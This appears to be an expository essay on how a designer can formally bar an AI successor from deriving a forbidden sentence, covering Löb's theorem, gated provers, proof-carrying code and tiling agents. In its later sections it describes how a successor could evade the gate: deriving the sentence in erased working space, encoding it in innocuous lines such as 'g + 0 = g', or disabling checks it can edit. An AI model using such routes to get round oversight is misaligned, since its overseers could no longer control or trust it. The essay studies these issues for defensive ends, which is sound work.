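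A successor with a weaker theory loses more than the missing axioms suggest. The cipher sentence φ has the form "every number passes a test that a machine can finish." Sentences of this form, including Goldbach's conjecture, are called *universal*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* recounts that Hilbert noticed in 1928 that if elementary methods could prove the strong theory consistent, they could also prove every universal sentence that the strong theory proves.

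The same reasoning applies to the designer. Suppose T proves Con(S), and S proves the universal sentence U that every number passes a certain computable test. T can verify that S proves U. T also proves that if some number failed the test, S would prove that it failed and so refute U, which would make S inconsistent. Since T proves that S is consistent, T proves U.

T therefore proves every universal sentence that a certified successor proves, as well as at least one that S doesn't, Con(S). On such sentences, the successor can be smarter than its designer only by searching better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this also means, under mild assumptions, that some translation turns every theorem of S into a theorem of T. In the cipher case, if S proves φ, then T does too.

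A theory can also be consistent but false. Let S be PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA). If S were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA would be inconsistent. But ZF proves that PA is consistent, so a designer working in ZF could certify the consistency of a successor that reasons from a false axiom.

### Assuming that the successor is consistent

The designer can leave S as strong as she likes if she settles for a conditional assurance: if S is consistent, then S does not prove φ. The best-known example concerns the continuum hypothesis (CH), which says that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as the natural numbers or as many as the real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* gives the two theorems that settled its status. In 1938 Gödel defined a minimal universe of sets in which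 CH holds, which showed that if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with CH. A designer who forbids ¬CH needs this theorem. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to enlarge a universe of sets so that CH fails in it, which showed the same for ZFC with ¬CH, the result a designer needs if she forbids CH.

Neither theorem requires weakening the successor's theory, which could even have extra axioms. Work by Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others shows that the standard large cardinal axioms, which assert that various enormous infinities exist, cannot settle CH. A successor could add these axioms and prove universal sentences that ZFC cannot, such as Con(ZFC), and it would still not prove CH if its theory were consistent. The designer must assume Con(S) without proof, however, and she assumes more with each axiom she adds. If S is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including CH.

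For other sentences, the designer needs a stronger assumption from the start. Let PM be the statement that every set in a certain large class of definable sets of real numbers has a well-defined length. Suppose the designer forbids ¬PM. She would like to prove that if ZFC is consistent, then ZFC does not prove ¬PM, or equivalently, ZFC with PM is consistent. But Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that ZFC with PM proves Con(ZFC). If ZFC proved this conditional, ZFC with PM would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. She has to assume instead that ZFC with a strongly inaccessible cardinal is consistent.

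The cipher sentence φ is a worse candidate for such a proof than CH. Because φ is universal, if the attacking program fails on even one key, S can refute φ by running the program on that key. The designer could then prove the conditional assurance by producing the key, but she would no longer have a reason to forbid φ. If the program works on every key, φ is true, and she would have to show that S cannot prove it, as Paris and Harrington did with their statement for PA. Nothing suggests that a claim about a cipher would have that much logical strength.

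She also should not try to copy the combined result for CH, that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. If S does not refute φ, the program fails on no key, so φ is true. A proof that S neither proves nor refutes φ would therefore convince every reader that the attack works.

### When φ does follow from S

All these assurances require that S not prove φ. If S does prove φ, the claim that it doesn't is false and cannot be proved from sound axioms in any logic. T can verify S's proof, so T proves □ₛφ and, if consistent, cannot also prove ¬□ₛφ. The conditional assurance would then imply that S is inconsistent. But this case matters most to the mathematician, because a restriction on deriving φ is needed only if S can derive φ.

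She cannot find out whether φ is a theorem of S by trying to prove ¬□ₛφ and failing, because if S includes T, she should expect to fail either way.

Her real aim is that the successor never writes φ, which is a claim about a program. It can be true even if S is inconsistent, or if S proves φ but something in the program stops the line before it reaches memory. So the claim does not imply Con(S), and the six steps above do not apply to it. The restriction must therefore apply to the search rather than the theory.

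### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, tried instead to change what a reasoner must prove before it acts. He starts with a machine that may perform an action only after verifying a sentence A. If an assistant with the same axioms reports a proof of A, Löb's theorem prevents the machine from concluding A without checking the proof itself. For a designer, the action could be switching on the successor, and A could be the sentence that the successor's theory does not prove φ.

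A simple remedy is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable, or that A is provably provable, and so on. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from a MIRI workshop, objects that the machine may know that some number of repetitions of "provable" would be enough without knowing the number. Weaver gives another problem case, in which the machine might prove "A, or A is provable" without proving either half. Proving either half would permit the action, so proving the whole statement should too, but under the simple remedy it does not.

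He therefore adds a predicate W to the language. W(A) means that A is *assertible*, that is, that A has a perfect rational justification, whether or not any particular formal system proves it. W obeys six axioms.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| W(A ∨ B) ↔ W(A) ∨ W(B) | "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is or B is. |
| W(A ∧ B) ↔ W(A) ∧ W(B) | "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are. |
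| ∃n W(A(n)) → W(∃n A(n)) | If some instance is assertible, so is the claim that an instance holds. |
| W(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n W(A(n)) | A general claim is assertible exactly when all its instances are. |
| W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B)) | What follows assertibly from something assertible is assertible. |
| A → W(A) | If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this *capture*. |

The list leaves out the converse of capture, W(A) → A, which Weaver calls *release*. Adopting release would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including justifications that use release. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this kind of circularity with a mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis adviser did. Her adviser accepted it because an earlier adviser did, and so on through an infinite past in which nobody ever proved it. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, so the law of excluded middle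 does not automatically hold for sentences containing W.

A version of the liar paradox shows why he needs to omit both release and excluded middle. Let L be equivalent to ¬W(L), which means that L is not assertible. If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false, and by capture again ¬L is assertible. Without release or excluded middle, the argument stops there and reaches no contradiction. With release, W(L) would imply L, which is false, so L would not be assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so L would also be true. With excluded middle, L either is assertible or is not. If it is, L and ¬L are both assertible. If it isn't, L is both true and false. In both cases a contradiction becomes assertible.

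Let B be a base theory such as PA, and let B⁺ be B with the axioms for W and one further axiom, which states that all the others are assertible. Weaver shows that B⁺ proves, as a single sentence, that everything B⁺ proves is assertible. The argument is by induction on the lines of a proof. The other axioms are assertible by the further axiom, the further axiom is assertible by capture, and each inference from assertible lines yields an assertible line.

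B⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each number g, B⁺ proves the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1", because either g codes no such proof, which B⁺ can check, or it does, and then B⁺ is inconsistent and proves everything. This reasoning works inside B⁺, so B⁺ proves that all these sentences are provable, and hence assertible. The fourth axiom then combines them into W(Con(B⁺)).

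Gödel's theorem still holds, because B⁺ proves W(Con(B⁺)) but does not prove Con(B⁺). Only release would allow Con(B⁺) to be derived from W(Con(B⁺)). Someone who takes that step from outside B⁺ has moved to a stronger theory, just as a designer does when she adds Con(T) to T.

A designer can take comfort from W(Con(B⁺)) only if she already trusts B. Weaver proves that if the axioms of B are true, B⁺ proves no false sentence of arithmetic and does not prove any such sentence assertible. If B is only consistent, this can fail. When B is PA with ¬Con(PA), B⁺ is consistent, yet it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It also proves W(Con(B⁺)), so a designer cannot tell from that theorem alone whether her axioms are sound. Weaver notes that any model of B becomes a model of B⁺ if every sentence counts as assertible. The axioms for W therefore never require any sentence to be unassertible.

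Weaver's system lets the designer use a conditional assurance. The following short derivation does not appear in his paper. Suppose the designer and successor both reason in B⁺, and B⁺ proves that if B⁺ is consistent, it does not prove φ. By capture, this implication is assertible. The fifth axiom combines it with W(Con(B⁺)) to give W(¬□φ), which means it is assertible that the successor's theory does not prove φ. Under Weaver's licensing rule, W(A) permits any action that A permits. So if ¬□φ would permit the designer to switch the successor on, she may now do so.

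She still has no proof of ¬□φ. The rule allows her to act as though she had one. A human designer who trusted her axioms could just decide to do that, so the rule matters more for a machine designer, which needs an explicit criterion for when to act. If φ follows from true axioms in B, Weaver's theorem about false sentences ensures that B⁺ does not prove W(¬□φ) either.

### An assistant that may think but not act

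Weaver acknowledges that the problem becomes much harder when the first agent must approve in advance everything a second agent might do. One solution he offers is to forbid the second agent to act, so that it only proves theorems and the first agent decides how to use them. For a machine that modifies itself, the equivalent could be to put some of its source code off limits.

This is a sensible precaution against a successor that might do harm, but it does not help the mathematician, whose successor already only proves theorems and writes them down. Her rule limits what the successor may infer, so the successor breaks it as soon as it derives φ, even if it cannot act on the result.

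The licensing rule could even make a leak worse. Under ordinary rules, a machine designer that learns only that S proves φ cannot in general conclude φ without seeing the proof. Under Weaver's rule, that knowledge alone permits every action that φ would permit, so the successor could withhold the proof and still give its designer everything it needs to act.

The proposal becomes more useful if writing a line to memory counts as an action. The designer could then let the successor reason freely but refuse it permission to record φ. It would be natural to put the code that enforces this refusal off limits.

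### Löb-safe logics

Another response to Löb's theorem is to change the logic of belief. Logicians often describe an ideal reasoner with axioms for "believes" and "knows" that resemble the rules for the provability predicate. Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard systems fail once the reasoner can consider self-referential sentences. Löb's proof needs such a sentence and the three rules. The counterpart of rule 3 is *positive introspection*, the principle that whoever believes A also believes that they believe it. The standard logic of belief includes this principle and the principle that a reasoner never believes a contradiction. By Löb's argument, the two together imply that the reasoner does believe one.

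Ahrenbach's *Löb-safe* logics drop positive introspection but keep the principles that whatever a reasoner knows is true and that its beliefs are consistent. The stronger of the two adds that a reasoner believes A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A. Ahrenbach considered requiring the reasoner to believe that it knows A, but this would bring back positive introspection. Without that requirement, the reasoner is modest, since it need not think that all its beliefs amount to knowledge.

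Dropping positive introspection blocks Löb's argument about belief, but the logic of knowledge is still inconsistent if it allows self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach thinks it should. Let G be equivalent to "the reasoner does not know G". If the reasoner knew G, then G would be true, so the reasoner would not know G. This proves that the reasoner does not know G, which makes G a theorem. But Ahrenbach's logics keep the rule that the reasoner knows every theorem, so the reasoner knows G, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it does not use introspection.

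The logics don't help with arithmetic either. Although a logician can describe a reasoner without positive introspection, a designer cannot choose whether provability in S obeys rule 3. Boolos notes that all reasonable theories with a small amount of arithmetic satisfy the three rules. Ahrenbach presents the logics as a complement to provability logic, suited to reasoners that deal with the external world, and describes the agent of provability logic as "firmly embedded in the world of mathematical knowledge", which also fits the mathematician's successor.

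Giving up positive introspection might also create a problem for her. Suppose the successor enforces the limit by halting whenever it believes that it believes φ. Without positive introspection, it could believe φ without believing that it does, and the search would continue. A check that reads each line before it enters memory would catch φ whatever the successor believed about itself.

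## Checking each line of reasoning before it is written

The mathematician controls her successor's program as well as its axioms. She can let one part of the program search without restriction and use a fixed filter to control which lines of reasoning reach memory.

### A prover with a gate

The program below, and the proof about it, apply standard methods to the designer's problem. Neither is a published result about successors.

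```
memory := empty
repeat forever:
    x := propose(memory)
    if barred(x) = no and follows(x, memory) = yes:
        add x to memory
```

All of the successor's intelligence is in `propose`, which can be any program that reads the stored lines and returns a new one. `barred` always returns yes or no in finite time. To ban φ alone, it compares x with φ symbol by symbol. `follows` checks that x is an axiom of S or comes from stored lines by one application of a rule of proof, so a long argument must enter memory one line at a time. `propose` must have no way to change the gate, and no way to change the memory except by returning lines for the gate to check.

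The designer can prove by induction that memory never contains a barred line:

1. Before the first pass through the loop, memory is empty.
2. Suppose memory contains no barred line after n passes. The next pass either leaves memory unchanged or adds one line x, and it adds x only if `barred` has answered no. So memory contains no barred line after n + 1 passes.

If `propose` runs forever on some pass, the program adds nothing more, and the conclusion still holds.

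This argument covers every line that `propose` might return, so the designer doesn't have to predict any of them. That meets Yudkowsky's requirement that the successor's choices appear only inside "for every" and "there is". The argument also doesn't depend on the `follows` test. If the designer deleted it, memory would fill with nonsense but still not contain φ. So she doesn't have to assume anything about the axioms of S, not even that they are consistent. If S were inconsistent, the successor could write any sentence except the barred ones.

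She also needs very little arithmetic. Given a finite list of proposals, a machine can compute the resulting memory and check it for a barred line, in a number of steps that it can bound in advance. Primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA, allows induction over properties that can be checked this way. A designer who accepted only that theory could verify a successor that reasons from ZFC and large cardinal axioms. The result holds even if S proves φ, in which case no proof about S could have helped her. `propose` might then return φ on every pass, but the gate would reject it each time.

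Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a related problem in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. Their agent acts only after it finds a proof that the action will achieve its goal, and a designer can verify by inspecting its code that every action passes this check. To conclude that the actions will in fact achieve the goal, she must also assume that whatever the agent proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents her from assuming this. The mathematician needs only the inspection, because her restriction concerns which lines pass the check, not whether they are true.

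A similar induction appears in work on programs that repair code. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers small programs that combine a row of true-or-false inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. Each junction uses AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). A repair agent may change any junction except the top one, which stays AND. Lu proves that the agent can never produce a program that outputs true exactly when the left half of the inputs is all true or the right half is. Such a program would have to output true when the left half is all true and the right half is all false. But all three operations turn two falses into false, so by induction the right side of the tree outputs false, and so does the AND at the top.

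This proof holds for any method of choosing repairs, but it would fail if the agent could bypass the top junction. Lu also measured how much a better method helps. With eight inputs and every junction editable, an agent that tried repairs blindly needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average, and one that learned from its failures needed about 10. Both agents could reach the same 2,187 functions.

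### Proof assistants with a small kernel

Proof assistants, programs for building machine-checked proofs, have separated search from checking since the 1970s. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, traces one version of this design to a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's Stanford LCF stored whole proofs on a computer with little more than a megabyte of memory. In the next system, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept only the theorems and discarded the steps. To stop anything else from passing as a theorem, he made "theorem" a protected data type. Its starting values are axioms, and only the rules of inference can produce new theorems. According to the system's 1979 preface, quoted by Paulson (2012) in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, this security holds "whatever complex procedures" users define.

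The code that defines the data type is called the *kernel*, and it plays the role of `follows`. A designer could add `barred` to the kernel by making every rule of inference compare its result with φ before returning it. No search procedure could then produce a theorem object that states φ.

Some proof assistants instead save each proof in full, so that a small independent program can check it later. Paulson calls this the de Bruijn criterion. A sceptic then has to trust only the logic and their own checker. But a saved proof includes all its intermediate steps, so a designer who wanted saved proofs would have to test every step. Otherwise φ could appear partway through the proof of something harmless.

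Either design can fail if the checker has a bug. In July 2026, the developers of the proof assistant Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of a falsehood past the kernel. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the kernel generated a definition that was missing certain parameters, so it never checked them. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two independent checkers therefore protect less well against a deliberate attack than against accidental mistakes.

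In the mathematician's program, an error of this kind in `follows` would let false lines into memory. It would not let in φ itself, because `barred` compares symbols and does not check proofs, but the successor could then record any paraphrase of φ without first proving it.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead the checker. A designer who thinks her successor might look for ways around the restriction should prepare for deliberate deception. Lean's Comparator tool guarantees that an accepted proof proves exactly the statement the user supplied, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's checks. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the untrusted code does not escape its sandbox.

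Unlike `barred`, which works from forbidden statements, Comparator works from a list of permitted ones. Such a list rejects every unfamiliar paraphrase of φ, but it would also reject theorems that the mathematician hasn't thought of and wants her successor to discover.

### Letting the successor supply the proof

A simple checker can enforce complicated rules if whoever submits something must also prove that it follows them. Necula and Lee (1996) used this idea in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* to let an operating system run programs from untrusted sources. The system publishes a safety policy, and each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

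*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the method in detail. The recipient's computer reads the submitted machine code and mechanically derives a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose proof ensures that the program is safe. The program's author derives the same formula, proves it, and sends the proof with the code. Necula's main example is a short program that adds up the integers in a list. The proof ensures that the program reads only memory addresses the policy allows. The author has to state a property that holds on every pass through the program's loop, just as the mathematician did for her gate.

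Finding the proof may be hard, but the recipient only has to check it once and can then run the program at full speed. The recipient must trust the checker and the safety policy, but not the author. If someone alters the code or the proof, the check usually fails, but if it passes, the altered program is still safe. The checker can also be short. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) reports a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code.

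This arrangement suits a designer whose successor is better at finding proofs than she is. Suppose the successor proposes a faster version of the gate. The designer may not be able to see why the new code rejects the same lines as the old, but she can require a proof in T that it does and check the proof.

The method cannot enforce a ban that covers every wording of φ. The successor would have to attach a proof that T does *not* prove the new line equivalent to φ, and if T is consistent, it has no such proof. The stronger theory S might have one, but the designer would have to trust S before accepting it.

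*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to check an AI agent's actions one at a time. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may spend at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send a passport only to the consulate. With every request, the agent must submit a proof that the action keeps to these terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the request. If a fraudulent email tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to another address, the agent cannot prove that the recipient is permitted, so the Airlock does not send it. The guarantee also holds for hostile agents, because it doesn't depend on why the agent made the request.

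*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant in which the checker sees a short certificate instead of all the private data behind it. This might appeal to the mathematician, who would rather not read a proof that could reveal φ.

AI agents can write the checkers too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), they write both the code and machine-checked proofs that it is correct. People still review the specifications, and the method still relies on the proof tools, the compilers and the code that reads the input files. According to the paper, some protective tools run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could deliberately disable them. Similarly, `propose` could disable a gate that it was able to edit.

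Human review matters because a perfect proof about the wrong specification is worthless. Paulson worries about this most where a formal definition has to match something in the real world, as in computer security. The mathematician's specification is a test called `barred`. Her proof shows that lines that fail the test stay out of memory, but she has to judge whether the test picks out the lines she is worried about.

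### Reasoning outside the gate

Ciliberto and colleagues emphasise that their system never inspects the agent's internals. The agent may plan to misuse the passport, as long as it never gets to do so. This is enough for a contract, but the mathematician's rule is about inference, and her proof covers only what is in memory. `propose` needs some working space, and it could derive φ there on every pass.

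She could erase the working space after each pass and limit how long a pass may last. The successor could then derive φ outside memory only if the derivation from the stored lines fit within one pass. This makes long hidden proofs harder, but short ones remain possible. If `propose` is a trained neural network, its reasoning may not consist of readable lines.

The successor could also store its conclusion in a form that `barred` does not recognise. Let g be the code number of φ. The sentence g + 0 = g is true, has a short proof and looks nothing like φ, so the gate lets it through. If `propose` writes such a line only after proving φ, a later pass can read the line, decode g, and take φ as proved. She could have `barred` decode every number in a line, but the successor could write g + 1 instead. No machine can recognise every paraphrase of φ, and this line isn't even a paraphrase, because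 it signals φ only through the way `propose` uses it.

A successor might also change its notation openly, for instance to store sentences more compactly. Lu's framework, which helps with part of this problem, compares checking systems by the set of tasks for which each can accept some solution. Lu proves that moving a check between the submission rules and the final verifier doesn't change this set, as long as the check rejects the same records in both places. The mathematician can therefore test for φ either as soon as `propose` returns a line or after `follows` approves it, and the same lines will reach memory.

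But Lu requires an explicit translation before comparing systems that encode their records differently, and notes that the result about moving checks does not cover every change of representation. A designer who permits a new notation should therefore have the gate translate each line into the old notation before testing it, and reject any line that has no translation. Without this step, her induction proof would still be valid, but `barred` might no longer detect φ.

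### Programs built to be checked

The induction was easy because the designer wrote the loop with the proof in mind. She would have no general way to find out whether an arbitrary program ever writes φ. For any program p, she could build a program q that runs p without writing anything, then writes φ if p stops. A test for whether q ever writes φ would therefore also be a test for whether p ever stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can decide this for every program.

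Henry Gordon Rice proved the general theorem in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program outputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no machine can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Examples of such properties are "never writes φ", "writes only true sentences" and "writes at least one theorem about primes".

Rice's theorem still allows the designer to verify particular programs, but whether she can depends on how she writes them. Suppose that T is consistent, and that S includes T but does not prove φ. A program that lists the theorems of S without any gate will never write φ, but T cannot prove this, because such a proof would show that S does not prove φ. If the designer adds the test for φ, the program writes the same lines as before, because the test never has to reject anything, but T now proves that the program never writes φ.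 The designer should therefore accept only programs whose structure makes the proof possible, even though many of the others are harmless.

### Testing a replacement

The successor may eventually propose new code for itself, and something has to decide whether to accept it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic test could do this reliably. The test must always stop and answer "accept" or "reject". It is *sound* if it accepts only genuine improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. They proved that no such test is both sound and complete, and the main theorems were also checked in Lean.

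The proof uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. A candidate to replace it runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way, much as the diagonal lemma does for sentences.) The test therefore either accepts a program that is no better or rejects a real improvement.

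The same argument applies to the designer's restriction. Suppose the candidate writes φ if the test accepts the candidate, and writes only 2 + 2 = 4 if the test rejects it. Any test meant to accept exactly the programs that never write φ will be wrong about this candidate.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's, but their proof constructs a specific program that defeats the test, and they extend it to several workarounds a designer might try. A procedure that only has to find one improvement among a stream of proposals still fails, even if it can read the code that generates them. A test that flips coins and may err up to a third of the time also fails, because a machine could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the test secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but it still exists, and a successor that sees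 enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorem does not apply to a test that consults a person.

The procedure can decide reliably if the designer sets limits in advance on how many candidates it considers, how long it spends generating each one, and how long it runs each one. It can then simulate every candidate within those limits and will find an improvement if there is one. The contrary candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole procedure inside itself and would exceed its time limit.

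But the procedure now measures only what happens within the limit. If the mathematician runs a candidate for a million steps and sees no φ, the candidate may still write φ on the next step. Moser and colleagues show that a similar gap can widen over repeated updates. In their example, each update to a program makes one slow correct answer fast and replaces another slow correct answer with a wrong one. A test with a time limit counts only the fast correct answers. With 100 tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to 50 over 50 updates, while the number of tasks the program actually solves falls from 100 to 50. They suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit.

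The designer does not need a test that is both sound and complete, because rejecting a harmless program is a far less serious mistake than accepting one that writes φ. Moser and colleagues recommend tests that accept an update only if it comes with a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003), for example, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. Such a test is sound if its proof system is, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

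The mathematician can use an even simpler test, accepting a replacement only if it is her original loop with a different `propose` that still has no other way to change the memory or the gate. A machine can compare the rest of the text symbol by symbol, and her induction proof already covers every program that passes. The test rejects all other programs, including safe ones that would have run faster.

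## Keeping the check in place when successors build successors

The mathematician's test for replacements works because it never lets the gate change. But a better successor might find a faster way to check proofs, adopt a notation that the old gate cannot read, or build a separate program on another machine. Each new program could build more. She wants all of them to keep φ out of memory, but she won't be there to inspect the later ones.

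### A program that approves its successors

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by cousin_it, reduces this to a toy problem. A program X is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y as its successor, given Y's source code. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those accept does too, and so on. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, studies which of these programs can accept themselves.

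The mathematician can replace the chocolate with her ban. Call a program *clean* if it never writes φ itself. Call it *good* if it is clean and every finite chain of acceptances that starts from it contains only clean programs. It follows that

good(X) ↔ clean(X) and, for every Y, if X accepts Y, then good(Y).

Payor defines goodness through finite chains because this line alone would define it in terms of itself.

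A natural candidate is a program B whose gate bars φ and that accepts a program Y exactly when T proves good(Y). If everything T proves is true, B accepts only good programs, so B is good. But T cannot prove that B is good. Let D be a program that writes φ immediately and stops.

1. Suppose T proves good(B).
2. Then T proves that B accepts only good programs. For D, this is □good(D) → good(D).
3. Running D shows that it writes φ, so T proves ¬good(D).
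4. From lines 2 and 3, T proves ¬□good(D).
5. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so ¬□good(D) implies Con(T). T therefore proves Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent.

Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove good(B), and B rejects even an exact copy of itself. A designer who reasons in T and holds her own work to the same standard could not switch B on.

The 2017 post considers a repair that lets X assume that it is good. X would accept Y exactly when T proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts D. T can prove that if X is good, everything it accepts is good. So T proves that if X accepts D, then if X is good, D is good. "X accepts D" means that T proves "if X is good, then D is good", so T has proved an instance of its own soundness schema for that sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence itself, and X therefore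 accepts D. The same argument works for every other program.

### Why each theory must be weaker than the one before

The original form of the problem concerns the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, which act only on a proof that the action will achieve a goal G. Suppose that one of them, A₁, considers building another, A₀. A₁ knows only that A₀ will take an action b after proving, in its theory T₀, that b leads to G. To conclude that A₀'s actions will in fact lead to G, A₁ has to prove that

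for every action b, if T₀ proves "b leads to G", then b leads to G.

This is part of the soundness schema for T₀. A consistent T₀ cannot in general prove it, so A₁ needs a stronger theory, and an agent that builds A₁ needs one stronger still. An agent can therefore trust only successors that use weaker theories than its own.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, shows that an agent can justify only a limited number of rewrites in this way. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to one with T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and cannot justify another by the same argument. Every rewrite uses up a level, even one that changes nothing important, so starting with T₇₀₀ would only postpone the problem.

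Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, has the same problem when it evaluates a successor that uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares identify a further difficulty in proving that rewriting is better than not rewriting. If the machine does not rewrite itself, it remains a Gödel machine whose theory it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent machine might approve any policy, including the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

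The mathematician uses the theories in such a chain only to approve successors. The ability to approve changes runs out, but the axioms that the successor uses for number theory can stay as strong as she likes in every generation, because her proof about the gate does not depend on them.

### Accepting only copies of the gate

The simplest solution is to approve successors by comparing texts, as the mathematician already does for replacements. Let E be her loop with that comparison built in, so that E accepts Y only if Y is E's own text with a different `propose`. In any chain that starts from E, the first program has the gate, and if one program has it, the next does too, so by induction on the length of the chain, they all have it. T therefore proves good(E). The proof does not need the assumption that T's theorems are true, because E compares texts and does not act on anything that T proves.

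*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a more flexible version. In its example, an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but it may replace itself with an updated version. It could require a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement, and also check that the update's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either the same text as before or missing. The update may change anything else. The designer has to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that their conclusions are true.

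The 2017 post describes the exact-copy rule as too sensitive to implementation details. A program that differed from E only in the name of a variable in its gate would fail. The rule also preserves mistakes. Lean's developers fixed their kernel in July 2026 by changing code that the rule would freeze, so a successor bound by the rule could not have installed the fix.

She could instead use proof-carrying code and accept a new gate if it comes with a proof that it is at least as strict. Fallenstein and Kumar mention a similar rule in the theorem prover Milawa, which lets a new version replace its whole proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. A comment on the 2017 post proposes the corresponding rule for successors and credits it to someone called Wei. Under this rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts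 only programs that X accepts. A program with this rule accepts itself, since any program accepts only what it accepts. But the range of acceptable programs can never grow from one generation to the next. Using the rule also means relying on proofs again, so its user has to trust PA.

### Putting a task off forever

If agents can trust only successors that use a lower theory, the chain of successors can still continue forever, provided there is always a lower theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on, in which each theory proves the soundness schema of the next. An agent using T–n can therefore build a successor that uses T–(n+1). The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they prove false sentences.

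Fallenstein and Soares explain what goes wrong with an example called the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it may wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

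Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes this precise. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only *nonstandard models*. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms hold. The standard model of PA contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains elements larger than all of these.

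A derivation for theories that a machine can list shows how the button leads to this conclusion. Suppose that agent n presses the button exactly when T–(n+1) does *not* prove that some later agent will press it. The following argument can be carried out in T–n. Either agent n presses the button, or T–(n+1) proves that a later agent will. In the second case, a later agent does press it, because T–(n+1) is sound. So T–n proves that agent n or a later one presses the button. This holds for every n, so T–(n+1) proves that some agent after agent n will press it, and agent n therefore does not. Nobody ever presses the button, yet every theory in the sequence proves that somebody will. That sentence can be true in a nonstandard model, because the agent who presses the button can have one of the additional elements as its number, which no real agent has.

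An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot argue this way, because ZFC does not prove its own soundness. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC, and they warn that any remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Why "never" needs only consistency

The mathematician's ban requires each successor to keep φ out of its own memory, whatever later successors do, so none of them can put off complying. If one fails, it fails at a definite step.

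Suppose a program Y is not good. Then a finite chain of acceptances leads from Y to a program that writes φ. Each acceptance and the writing of φ happen at particular steps, so a long enough run of the programs would show the whole chain. PA can verify the record of that run, so PA proves ¬good(Y). If T includes PA and also proves good(Y), T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T includes PA and is consistent, every program it proves good is good.

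The same reasoning applies to any universal sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove such a sentence only if it is true, because if the sentence were false, the theory could refute it with a counterexample. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives "do not destroy the world" as another goal of this kind, provided that a machine could compute whether the world survives up to any given time.

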